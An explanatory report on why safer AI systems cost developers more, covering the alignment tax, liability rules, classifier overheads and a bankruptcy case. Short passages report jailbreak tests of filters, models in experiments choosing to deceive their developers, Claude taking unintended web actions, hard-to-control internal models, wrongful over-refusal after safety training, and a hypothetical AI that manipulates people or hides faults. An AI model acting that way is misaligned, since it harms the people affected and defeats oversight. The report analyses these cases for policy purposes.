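# When the safer AI system is also the cheaper one

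## What it means for the safer system to be the cheaper one

A developer can usually make an artificial intelligence (AI) system less dangerous by spending more on it. The developer can train the system longer to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, test it before release, monitor its use afterwards, or delay its release for a few months. These safeguards take money and time, so the safer system is normally more expensive. But a safeguard pays for itself if it saves the company from a large enough loss or brings in enough extra business, and then a company that cares only about profit would still choose the safer system. Courts, insurers, large customers and governments can make that more or less likely.

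Whether the safer system is cheaper also depends on whose costs are counted. The developer pays for the safeguard, and customers may face a higher price or a more cautious product. The accident it prevents might have hurt either of them, or somebody who never dealt with the company. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes intimate images that AI tools make of real people without their consent. A developer that filters out such images pays for the extra computing power and may lose some subscribers, while the person in the picture, who gains most from the filter, has no part in the sale. The filter may therefore be well worth its cost to society and still be an expense for the developer.

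### The safety tax

AI researchers use "safety tax" or "alignment tax" to mean the extra money, time or loss of performance that a safer AI system involves compared with a less safe one of equal use. ("Alignment" means getting a system to do what people intend.) The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term in an August 2019 talk for the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". According to Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax*, he credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The LessWrong entry *Alignment Tax* counts developers' time, extra computing and lost performance, and describes two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to release the less safe system. At the maximum tax, making the system safe removes all its usefulness, so developers can only choose between an unsafe system and none.

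Christiano saw two ways to respond to the tax. Companies and governments can become willing to pay it, or researchers can reduce it by making safe methods cheaper. The researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's post of the talk, *AI alignment landscape* (2019), wrote that part of policy work belongs to the first response because it improves the ability to pay. Liability and purchasing rules fit there because they give developers a reason to pay the tax without lowering it.

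Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax means the safer model does worse at some task. A development tax is the effort and expense of making the model safer, including researchers' time, computing, and wages for the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the wait between having a raw trained model and one safe enough to release. Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by how much extra computing the safer model needs at the time of use to perform as well as the other model. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing, and the tax is 100%.

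How much such a percentage matters depends on what it is a percentage of. Leike imagines AI systems doing safety research at a pre-tax cost of 1% of a new model's development budget. A 1,000% tax would raise that cost to only 11% of the budget, which a developer might well accept. For a product in a competitive market, he thinks even a 10% tax could be prohibitive, because customers can switch so easily.

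The alignment tax can also be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) points out that alignment has made virtually all leading models more capable, and that GPT-4 is far more useful than the raw model underneath it. But this mostly concerns training that makes a model do what its user wants, which users pay for. Refusing to help a user build a weapon benefits people other than the paying user.

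### Costs that land on other people

Economists treat this problem as an externality, a cost that an activity puts on people outside the deal. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) gives the standard example of a polluter who counts the direct costs of production but leaves out the neighbours' medical bills. The polluter's private cost is then lower than the social cost (the total cost to everyone), so the polluter produces too much. Internalization means making the party that creates a risk bear its cost.

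The British economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments do this with a tax equal to the harm. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties can sometimes settle the matter themselves. For example, a landlord could pay a factory to cut its smoke, and both would gain if the rents rose by more than the payment. As Helbling explains, such bargains require clear property rights, cheap negotiation and two sides that know the same facts. These conditions rarely hold for victims of AI accidents. The people a fraudster will cheat next year using an AI model don't yet know they will be victims, so they cannot jointly pay the developer for a better filter.

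Third-party harm, meaning harm to people who are neither the developer nor its customers, needs its own name because customers are in a stronger position than third parties. In Shavell's (2005) survey of the economics of accident law, *Liability for Accidents*, customers compare products by their "full price", which is the market price plus the accident losses they expect to bear themselves. If they can see how risky each firm's product is, they buy from the careful firm, and the market produces the right amount of care without any law. If they know only the average risk across the industry, no firm can charge more for being careful, and without liability none takes care. Third parties don't buy the product, so its price can't reflect their losses, however well-informed everyone is.

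Some AI harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and Bengio and colleagues note that this gives companies less reason to invest in safety. Some of the costs are small and widely spread, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes among them the time and money people spend checking whether an AI system's output is true.

A model of security breaches in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) gives a way to measure the gap. Suppose a breach costs outsiders e times as much as it costs the firm. The total damage is then 1 + e times the firm's own loss, so the firm bears a fraction 1/(1 + e) of it. That fraction is one half if outsiders lose as much as the firm does, and one tenth if they lose nine times as much. It is called the internalized share, written λ (lambda), and it is the part of the expected harm that the developer itself pays for.

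### When the safeguard pays

The test is based mainly on Shavell's model of accidents. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, and h the harm if one occurs. The best level of spending for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the sum of spending on care and expected harm. A firm that must pay for all the harm minimizes the same sum, so it chooses the same x. A firm that pays for only a share λ of the harm minimizes x + λp(x)h, so it spends less on care.

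How far a firm's safety spending falls short of what would be best for society depends on how quickly extra spending stops helping. For everyday failures such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes that accidents fall as a power of the amount of safety-training data. If doubling the spending halves the accidents, a firm with λ at 30% spends about 55% of what would be best for society (the square root of 0.3). So a firm with a low λ may still spend something on safety.

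Many decisions are closer to yes or no, however: a company runs the monitoring system or it doesn't. For a single safeguard, the safer system is the cheaper one for its developer when

**c + d < λ(p₀ − p₁)H + b**

On the left, c is the developer's cost for the safeguard and d is the cost of any delay it causes. On the right, p₀ is the chance of an accident without the safeguard, p₁ is the chance with it, and H is the harm if the accident happens. Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by H, so the safeguard lowers it by (p₀ − p₁)H, and the developer saves only the share λ of that amount. The last term, b, is any other gain, such as extra sales.

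Society's version of the test sets λ to 100%. It also leaves out any part of d and b that just moves between companies. When a cautious developer loses a sale to a rival, the developer is worse off, but the customer still gets a product.

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It causes no delay and brings no extra sales, so d and b are zero. Expected harm falls from $40 million a year to $20 million. Society should buy the safeguard because it saves $20 million for $10 million. The developer saves λ times $20 million, which covers the cost only if λ exceeds 50%. If λ is 30%, the developer saves $6 million and loses $4 million a year by buying the safeguard.

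It also matters who bears the other 70%. Suppose customers bear 10% of the harm and third parties 60%. The safeguard is then worth $2 million a year to customers and $12 million to third parties. Customers who fully understood the risk would pay at most $2 million more, half of the $4 million the developer needs to break even on the safeguard. Together, the developer and its customers would gain $8 million from a safeguard that costs $10 million, so they would agree to go without it even if they bargained honestly and knew all the facts.

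### What moves each term

Liability raises λ by making the developer pay for more of the harm, though never more than the company owns. Insurance raises λ if the premium drops when the developer adds the safeguard, because the safeguard then saves it money. A flat premium lowers λ, because the developer pays the same whether or not it is careful and so tends to take less care (economists call this moral hazard).

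Purchasing rules affect b because a government that buys only from developers with the safeguard gives them sales they would not get without it. However, a developer may not keep all of the gain from safety. In Tsoy's model, the company that builds the AI model bears no accident costs, while the firms that use it in their products do. Those firms will pay the builder a higher fee for a safer model, but bargaining leaves them with part of the gain, so the builder may invest less in safety than would be best for the market as a whole.

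Computing power, or compute, affects c because filters, monitors and testing all use it. Competition mainly changes d. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, describes how a developer that slows down to invest in safety "bears a direct competitive cost" while the benefits go to society at large. The table shows how each term would have to change for the developer in the example, starting from λ at 30%.

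| Term | What moves it | What the developer needs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| λ, internalized share | Liability, insurance | A rise from 30% to 50% |
| b, other gains | Purchasing rules | $4 million a year in extra profit |
| c, cost of the safeguard | Price of compute | A fall from $10 million to $6 million |
| d, cost of delay | Competition between developers | No help available, since d is already zero; each $1 million of delay cost raises the break-even λ by 5 percentage points |

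In the last row, the safeguard loses money even at a λ of 100% once delay costs the developer more than $10 million a year, so no liability rule that stops at full compensation can make it profitable. Yet if the $10 million is only business that went to a faster rival, the safeguard is still worthwhile for society. Racing, where developers cut safety because arriving first is worth more to each of them, can therefore make liability fail where it would otherwise work.

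### How well anyone knows the numbers

The example depends on p₀, p₁ and H, and nobody knows these values well for a leading AI system. AI developers have no record of severe accidents comparable to car insurers' crash counts, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calls a direct mapping from a model's capabilities to its risk infeasible, so its method relies on experts' estimates. Bengio and colleagues find that developers' own safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power.

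Modest errors in these estimates change the answer. If the safeguard removes half a percentage point of risk instead of a full point, expected harm falls by only $10 million, and society just breaks even. If the accident would cost $20 billion instead of $2 billion, the safeguard pays for any developer with a λ above 5%. The developer also bases its decision on its own guesses about the probabilities. A company that believes the safeguard removes half a point, when it removes a full one, behaves as if its λ were half as large, so optimism about risk can cancel much of the effect of liability.

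The uncertainty is much greater for catastrophes. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Their median forecast for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. At $10 million a life, roughly the value that US regulators use, the harm from such an epidemic would be $1 trillion, and the added risk would raise expected harm by $12 billion a year. This suggests that society could gain even from expensive safeguards. But the forecasts concern hypothetical models and cover all developers together, and $1 trillion is more than almost any company could pay.

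Human extinction is even harder to price. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports 1,321 AI researchers' answers to an earlier survey on how likely future AI advances are to cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. These answers estimate the overall risk, but the condition depends on how much one safeguard changes that risk, which is harder to guess. If humanity died out, no court or insurer would be left to collect, so only a charge due beforehand could affect what the developer does.

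## What safety costs an AI developer and what it saves

The costs of a safeguard are easier to measure than the risks it reduces. A developer can work out most of c from its computing bill and test scores, while p₀, p₁ and H are largely guesses. Even before any court or insurer is involved, a safeguard can cost a company in three ways. It uses computing power whenever somebody uses the model, it can make the model worse at ordinary work, and it can block requests the model should have answered. Developers also pay researchers and testers, but they say much less about that expense.

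### A filter whose price fell

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has twice published the cost of one safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) gives the earlier figures and describes a pair of filters for Claude. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. Both are language models trained to recognize requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In automated tests, the model with filters refused more than 95% of attempts to get around its safety training, compared with 14% for the model without them.

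The filters added 23.7% to inference, the computing a model uses to answer its users. They also raised Claude's refusal rate on real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. An early prototype refused far more because the team had put security first.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a replacement with a "relative compute overhead" of 3.5%. The paper's table sets the overhead of the older filters at 100, so the new system needs 3.5% as much computing as they did. If the older filters added 23.7% to the inference bill, the new system adds about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, which is the figure to compare with 23.7%.

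The new system refuses about a third fewer requests than an adjusted version of the older type of filter. Cunningham and colleagues changed how readily the older type refused, and it then turned away 0.073% of real requests, compared with 0.05% for the new system. Anthropic reports a larger drop of 87% because it compares the new rate with the old rate of 0.38%. The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results for four designs.

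| Design | Computing used (older filters = 100) | Real requests refused | Serious failures found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One strong filter on every conversation | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages, small model first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Two stages, probe first (final design) | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The second row shows a straightforward approach, in which a single strong filter checks the question and answer together. This halved the rate of serious failures but used 50% more computing than the old pair of filters. Nearly all of that computing went on harmless conversations.

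The two-stage design runs a cheap check on every conversation and an expensive check only on those the first one flags. Flagged conversations go to the second check instead of being refused, so the first can raise many false alarms without annoying users. In the first version, a small language model screened every conversation and flagged about 10% of them. It still accounted for about 77% of the total cost because it ran on everything.

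So the team replaced the small model with a probe, which is a simple formula applied to numbers Claude already computes while it writes. A probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word. Even a small separate filter would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the stronger filter, and the final decision combined both scores.

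The cheaper system seems to protect at least as well as the older filters. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older filters. That is a lower rate, though a single failure is too few to estimate the new system's rate precisely.

A change like this can matter more than a large change in the law. Suppose the $10 million safeguard in the running example is a filter of this kind, and all of its cost is inference. If the filter adds 23.7% to inference costs, the company's yearly inference bill without it is about $42 million. If it adds only 1%, the filter would cost about $420,000, and the λ needed to break even would fall from 50% to about 2%. The developer with a λ of 30% would then buy the filter without any new pressure.

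The filters' cost still grows with use. At 1%, a company that spends $10 billion a year on inference would pay $100 million a year for them. The filters also cover only one family of harms, and people spent more than 1,700 hours testing the final design alone.

### Training that makes the model worse

Safety training, unlike filtering, changes the model itself and can damage its other skills. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says that such training "inevitably" reduces a model's general performance. Some experiments show a very large loss.

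In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, an open model that reasons step by step before it answers, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They used two sets of examples. SafeChain has long reasoning before the answer, and DirectRefusal has a short fixed thought before the refusal. They measured the model's accuracy on two mathematics tests and one test of PhD-level science, and counted how many of 1,000 harmful prompts it answered harmfully.

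| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it cut accuracy by half and left the model worse than it had been before it was trained to reason. The safety training took only ten minutes on eight graphics processors, so a company that looked only at its small computing bill would have missed the loss of accuracy.

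SafeChain lowered scores less, though it didn't always work. A second model's science test score fell by only one point, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model lost eight points and became no safer.

These losses probably overstate what a careful developer pays. Huang and colleagues did the safety training last and used only safety examples, so nothing in the training helped the model keep its reasoning. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, instead train on safety and reasoning together. At each step they calculate the change to the model that would most improve safety, g_s, and the change that would most improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict (g_s·g_r < 0), they remove the part of the safety change that works against reasoning:

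**g̃_s = g_s − (g_s·g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r**

The corrected change g̃_s is perpendicular to g_r, so a small enough step should leave reasoning almost unchanged. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.50 to 64.82, while the average safety score rose from 44 to 93. On a 14-billion-parameter model, the five-test average rose slightly, from 73.35 to 73.84.

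However, much of the tax took the form of wrongful refusals. The smaller model refused 4.67% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts before the safety training and 47.67% after it. Extra training on harmless examples reduced this to 22.33%. The good reasoning scores seem to belong to the version that refused almost half, because its safety results are the same, so it is unclear whether one model can have both the preserved reasoning and the lower refusal rate.

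Protecting a model's skills also takes computing time. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar correction on Qwen2.5-7B, another open model. Ordinary safety training lowered the model's score for following instructions from 64.3 to 57.3, and the correction kept it at 63.0. The correction raised training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Safety training also made the model easier to mislead with deliberately confusing wording, and the correction hardly helped.

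Tests in English can miss some of the helpfulness a model loses when it is made safer. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four open models with altered copies that no longer tend to refuse. Both versions answered harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Another AI model judged which answer was more helpful, and the paper measured the loss as the rate at which this judge preferred the altered copy.

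This cost averaged 19.3 percentage points higher in five other languages than in English for Gemma-3, and 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5. About 30% of each gap disappeared when the researchers compared only answers of similar length. For Llama-3.3, the gap was only 0.6 points. For Qwen3, the cost was 10.3 points lower outside English, apparently because its safety training often failed to take effect in those languages. The abstract's statement that non-English users "consistently bear a higher Safety Cost" is therefore too strong.

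Refusals explained only part of these gaps. When both versions answered, the judge mostly preferred the more practical and complete answer. A developer that tracks only its refusal rate would miss this loss of quality, though its customers might notice it.

### When safety pays for itself

When the safety tax is negative, b is larger than c + d, so the developer gains even if λ is zero. Some writers on AI safety call this an "alignment windfall". For instance, a company that sells an AI research assistant may split each task into small steps that people can check, because its customers need accurate answers. This makes the product easier to supervise and sell.

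InstructGPT is the classic example. OpenAI made it in 2022 by training its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions, using examples and ratings from people. The raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI did not need a law to make it use such a method. The training weakened some other skills, so OpenAI mixed ordinary text back in to limit the damage. Sun and colleagues point out in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* that this remedy uses more computing.

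Newer models offer some support for the idea. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), researchers at Huawei compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. Customers already pay for reasoning because it helps with mathematics and code, so any safety it adds would be close to free. But in an experiment by Huang and colleagues, reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. A likely explanation is that reasoning helps a model apply safety rules its developer has taught it, but does little for a model that never learned them.

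*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes an inexpensive way to make a model safer, though it slightly reduces the model's ability. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one of them, about 1% of the training text was stories, articles and other documents about AI systems behaving well. They then asked each model to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of imagined situations, such as whether to deceive its developers. The ordinary model chose the unsafe action 45% of the time, and the model with the extra documents did so 9% of the time. On topics the documents hadn't covered, the rates were 40% and 6%. The extra documents lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by at most four points. Adding them only in the last tenth of this training gave most of the benefit, so a developer needn't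 retrain a model from scratch.

Training like InstructGPT's can teach a model helpfulness and refusals together, but customers pay mainly for the helpfulness. A company under pressure could drop the refusals by telling its raters to reward only helpfulness.

Safety work also has an opportunity cost. If a safety method improves a model a little but spending the same budget on ordinary research would improve it more, a profit-seeking company will still see the method as a tax.

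The safety improvements that are profitable may not prevent rare disasters. Customers quickly notice a model that makes mistakes every day, but they can't tell whether the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident is 2% or 1%, because most years pass without one either way. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to improve everyday reliability much faster than it reduces severe risks.

Some test results fit this worry. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety-trained models refused every plainly harmful request but gave unsafe answers in 18% and 45% of cases where the harmful purpose was less obvious. Tice and colleagues also gave their models the same standard safety training. Afterwards, even with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the unsafe action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one with the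 extra documents. They think this is partly because the standard training examples deal mostly with toxic content and misuse, and hardly at all with deception or power-seeking by the AI. These results show that a model can do well on one kind of safety and poorly on another. The tests used fairly small models, so they don't establish how often a leading commercial model would fail.

### What unsafe behavior costs the developer

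Some unsafe behavior already has consequences for the developers themselves. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, and the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It now has to build realistic copies of websites for such tests or go without the tests. Either option is a problem for a company whose customers want AI agents that can work on the real web.

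Withholding a whole model costs far more. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) wrote that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can…* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the Axios report, says staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training more powerful ones. Neither company had announced any of these plans.

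A model that customers can't use brings in no sales, although its developer has already paid to train it. It may still be useful inside the company, for example to speed up research. But keeping it internal doesn't remove the danger. The sources described models that were hard to control even during internal tests.

When a developer can't sell a product without a safeguard, the safeguard can pay for itself very quickly. Suppose a model would earn $500 million a year in profit, but its developer won't release it without a safeguard that costs $10 million a year. Just over a week of profit would cover that cost, even if λ is zero. Anthropic's filters are partly meant to make release possible. Sharma and colleagues developed them under the company's own safety policy, with the stated goal of allowing the wide release of models with advanced scientific abilities.

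This saving is available only if a working safeguard exists. According to Faisal, researchers have no reliable technical solution for some of the problems that concern staff. The saving also requires a developer that would hold the model back without the safeguard. A less cautious company that would release it anyway gets the $500 million either way, so the safeguard still loses that company money at a λ of 30%.

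## Liability for harm done by AI systems

A company that would release its model with or without a safeguard needs an outside reason to pay for one, and liability can be that reason. If people harmed by the model can sue the developer and win, the developer bears part of their loss, and λ rises. How far it rises depends on the legal rule, how many victims can prove a case, and how much the developer has to lose.

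### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care. The best-known test of how much care is enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge, the *Anna C*, that drifted loose in New York harbor in 1944 with nobody aboard and sank. To decide whether the owner should have kept somebody on the barge, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. The owner was careless if B was less than PL.

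Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so economists compare the burden with the drop in expected harm:

**B < (p₀ − p₁)H**

In the running example, B is $10 million and the right-hand side is $20 million, so a developer that leaves the safeguard out is negligent. Society would use the same test to decide whether to buy the safeguard, but a court applies it after the accident. Leaving the safeguard out would be reasonable if it cost $25 million a year, but very hard to defend at $420,000, the cost of the example's filter at Anthropic's newer overhead. Research that makes a safeguard cheaper can therefore raise the standard of care for every developer.

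Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however much care it took. In Shavell's analysis, strict liability and negligence both lead firms to take the right amount of care, provided that courts know the facts and firms can pay. Under strict liability, the developer's expected bill falls smoothly as the risk falls, and the safeguard cuts it from $40 million a year to $20 million. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing once it meets the required standard of care, so the safeguard cuts the bill from $40 million to zero. The safeguard therefore saves the developer more than it costs at any λ above 25% under negligence, compared with 50% under strict liability.

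Under negligence, however, a developer that has installed the safeguard is no longer liable, so it has no reason to reduce the remaining $20 million of expected harm or to ask whether it should release the model at all. Suppose the model earns $15 million a year after the cost of the safeguard and benefits nobody else. Releasing it causes society a net loss of $5 million a year. The developer would still release it under negligence, because it keeps the $15 million, but under strict liability it would lose $5 million a year and hold the model back.

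The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, thinks this gap is especially serious for AI. When a driver hits somebody, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that does all the standard training and testing is unlikely to be liable if a criminal gets around its safeguards and runs a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail. The standard precautions may also leave out a safeguard that nobody else has adopted yet, in which case adopting it saves a developer no money under negligence.

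Weil would apply strict liability to the most advanced AI systems, as US courts already do to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. A court would still have to decide whether the system caused the harm, but not whether the developer had been careful enough, which is hard to judge while the best practices are still being researched.

### Why developers pay for less than the harm

Many victims can't show that. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States. If the chatbot gives a patient false advice, the patient may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. The patient would also have to explain how an opaque system produced that answer. Other harms, such as Weil's examples of misinformation and election interference,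 are so diffuse that nobody has a claim.

*Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) reports that the solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for $110 million over false statements in Google's AI-generated search results, which the company blames for $24 million in lost sales in 2024. This case is easier to trace than fraud committed with a chatbot, because the statements appeared on Google's own page and named the company, while a fraud victim will rarely know which model the fraudster used.

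Contracts also lower λ. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, explains that software companies offer their products "as-is" and disclaim liability in terms that customers must accept. US courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago but have mostly left the software ones standing. Relying on these disclaimers can still be risky. One of Ball's examples is Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed how fast a user was moving. After fatal crashes, a federal appeals court let parents sue over the filter's design. Disclaimers also can't bind third parties, who never agreed to them.

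Most cases that go forward end in a settlement, often for less than the loss. Suppose a victim has lost $1 million and has an even chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $100,000. The victim should accept anything above $400,000, and the developer should offer up to $600,000. If they settle at the midpoint of $500,000, the developer pays half of the loss. The developer also bears legal fees and bad publicity, so settlements don't always lower λ as much as the payments alone would.

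These reductions multiply. If 70% of victims can prove their case and they settle for 60% of what they lost, λ is 42%. The safeguard then saves the developer $8.4 million a year, less than its $10 million cost, even though neither percentage looks very low by itself.

The last limit is the developer's wealth. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. A developer with $500 million in assets can lose only $500 million, even if a court orders it to pay the full $2 billion. Cutting the chance of the accident by one percentage point saves the developer 1% of $500 million, or $5 million a year, so it doesn't buy the $10 million safeguard. Its λ can't exceed 25% for an accident of this size, however good the courts are.

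The table compares the two rules for this developer and for one that could pay the whole $2 billion. It assumes that every victim wins, and that under negligence the court would expect the developer to have the safeguard.

| Rule and developer | Expected yearly bill without the safeguard | Expected yearly bill with it | Gain from buying it for $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, can pay in full | $40 million | $20 million | $10 million |
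| Negligence, can pay in full | $40 million | $0 | $30 million |
| Strict liability, $500 million in assets | $10 million | $5 million | −$5 million |
| Negligence, $500 million in assets | $10 million | $0 | $0 |

If the smaller developer is careful, it loses $5 million under strict liability but just breaks even under negligence. This complicates the case for strict liability, because many AI companies are small compared with the damage from the accidents people worry about. Negligence has this advantage only if the court finds that a careful developer would have used the safeguard.

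Limited assets also change which safeguards a developer prefers. Suppose a different safeguard leaves the chance of the accident at 2% a year but halves the damage, from $2 billion to $1 billion. That is worth $20 million a year to society, but under strict liability it is worth nothing to a firm with $500 million, because the accident would bankrupt it either way.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

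Character.AI, whose users chat with AI companions, shows how quickly a developer can lose its ability to pay. Investors valued it at more than $1 billion in March 2023. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent long periods talking to its chatbots. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the suit has since settled and that other families also sued. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026.

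The suits were not the only cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy, and perhaps not the main one. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said legal costs contributed, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

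*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports a winning bid of over $32 million for Character.ai's platform, brand and AI models. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney offered another $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the company's intellectual property. The court had not yet approved either sale in early December.

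Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million, so anyone with a claim against it may have to share the sale proceeds with other creditors. The company also asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims as far as the law allows (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the court agrees, the buyer can run the same platform without paying for most of the harm it did before the sale, though the buyer would still face suits over any new harm.

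In the running example, when Character.AI was worth $1 billion, its owners would have saved $10 million a year by cutting the chance of a ruinous accident by one percentage point, just enough to cover the safeguard. With $52 million left to lose, they would save about $520,000 a year, too little to cover the safeguard, even though the company's users could come to just as much harm as before.

Legal pressure had some effect on Character.AI before any jury had reached a verdict. In late 2025, with suits pending and regulators pressing it, the company gave up part of its audience by barring users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. But those suits concerned harm to individual users whose families had chat logs and a clear defendant, and a developer can expect far fewer such cases from third parties.

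### Punitive damages for near misses

If a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, courts could make it pay earlier, when something smaller goes wrong. Weil's main proposal is that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that shows it could easily have caused an uninsurable one. An uninsurable harm is one too large for any company or insurer to pay for.

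His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some become seriously ill. They could sue for their injuries in the ordinary way. But the case also shows that the company released a system that deceives people to reach its goals, and a more capable system with the same fault might do much greater damage. Punitive damages would make the company pay for having taken that larger risk.

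The right amount depends on how common such near misses are. Suppose a catastrophe would cost C, and N near misses happen for every catastrophe. If each near miss costs the developer C/N, its payments over time add up to the harm from the catastrophe. A court can collect C/N only if the developer or its insurer has that much. If the most it can collect in one case is A, the method works for catastrophes up to

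**C = N × A**

In the running example, suppose ten near misses happen for every $2 billion accident, and the safeguard halves the chance of both. The developer would then owe $200 million in punitive damages for each near miss, which it can pay because it has $500 million. The safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a near miss from 20% to 10%, so it saves the developer an average of $20 million a year from these damages alone. The developer skipped the safeguard under ordinary strict liability, but would now buy it.

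The method does not work well for the largest disasters. With A at $500 million, 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would cover a harm of $500 billion, but ten would cover only $5 billion. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Covering a harm that large would take 32,000 near misses. An AI system that hides its faults until it can do serious damage might produce no near misses, a limit Weil acknowledges.

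Courts would also struggle to set the amount, because they would have to estimate C and N for an event that has never happened, and experts disagree enormously about the risks of catastrophe. If the court's estimate of C is ten times too high, so are the damages. US law also limits punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few would be constitutional if they went far beyond nine times the victim's compensation. A near miss that does $1 million of damage could then support an award of about $9 million, far less than $200 million.

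Large penalties for small incidents might also encourage developers to hide the incidents, since publishing a worrying failure would give evidence to anyone the developer had harmed. The proposal would probably need reporting duties like those in California and New York, and fines large enough to deter concealment.

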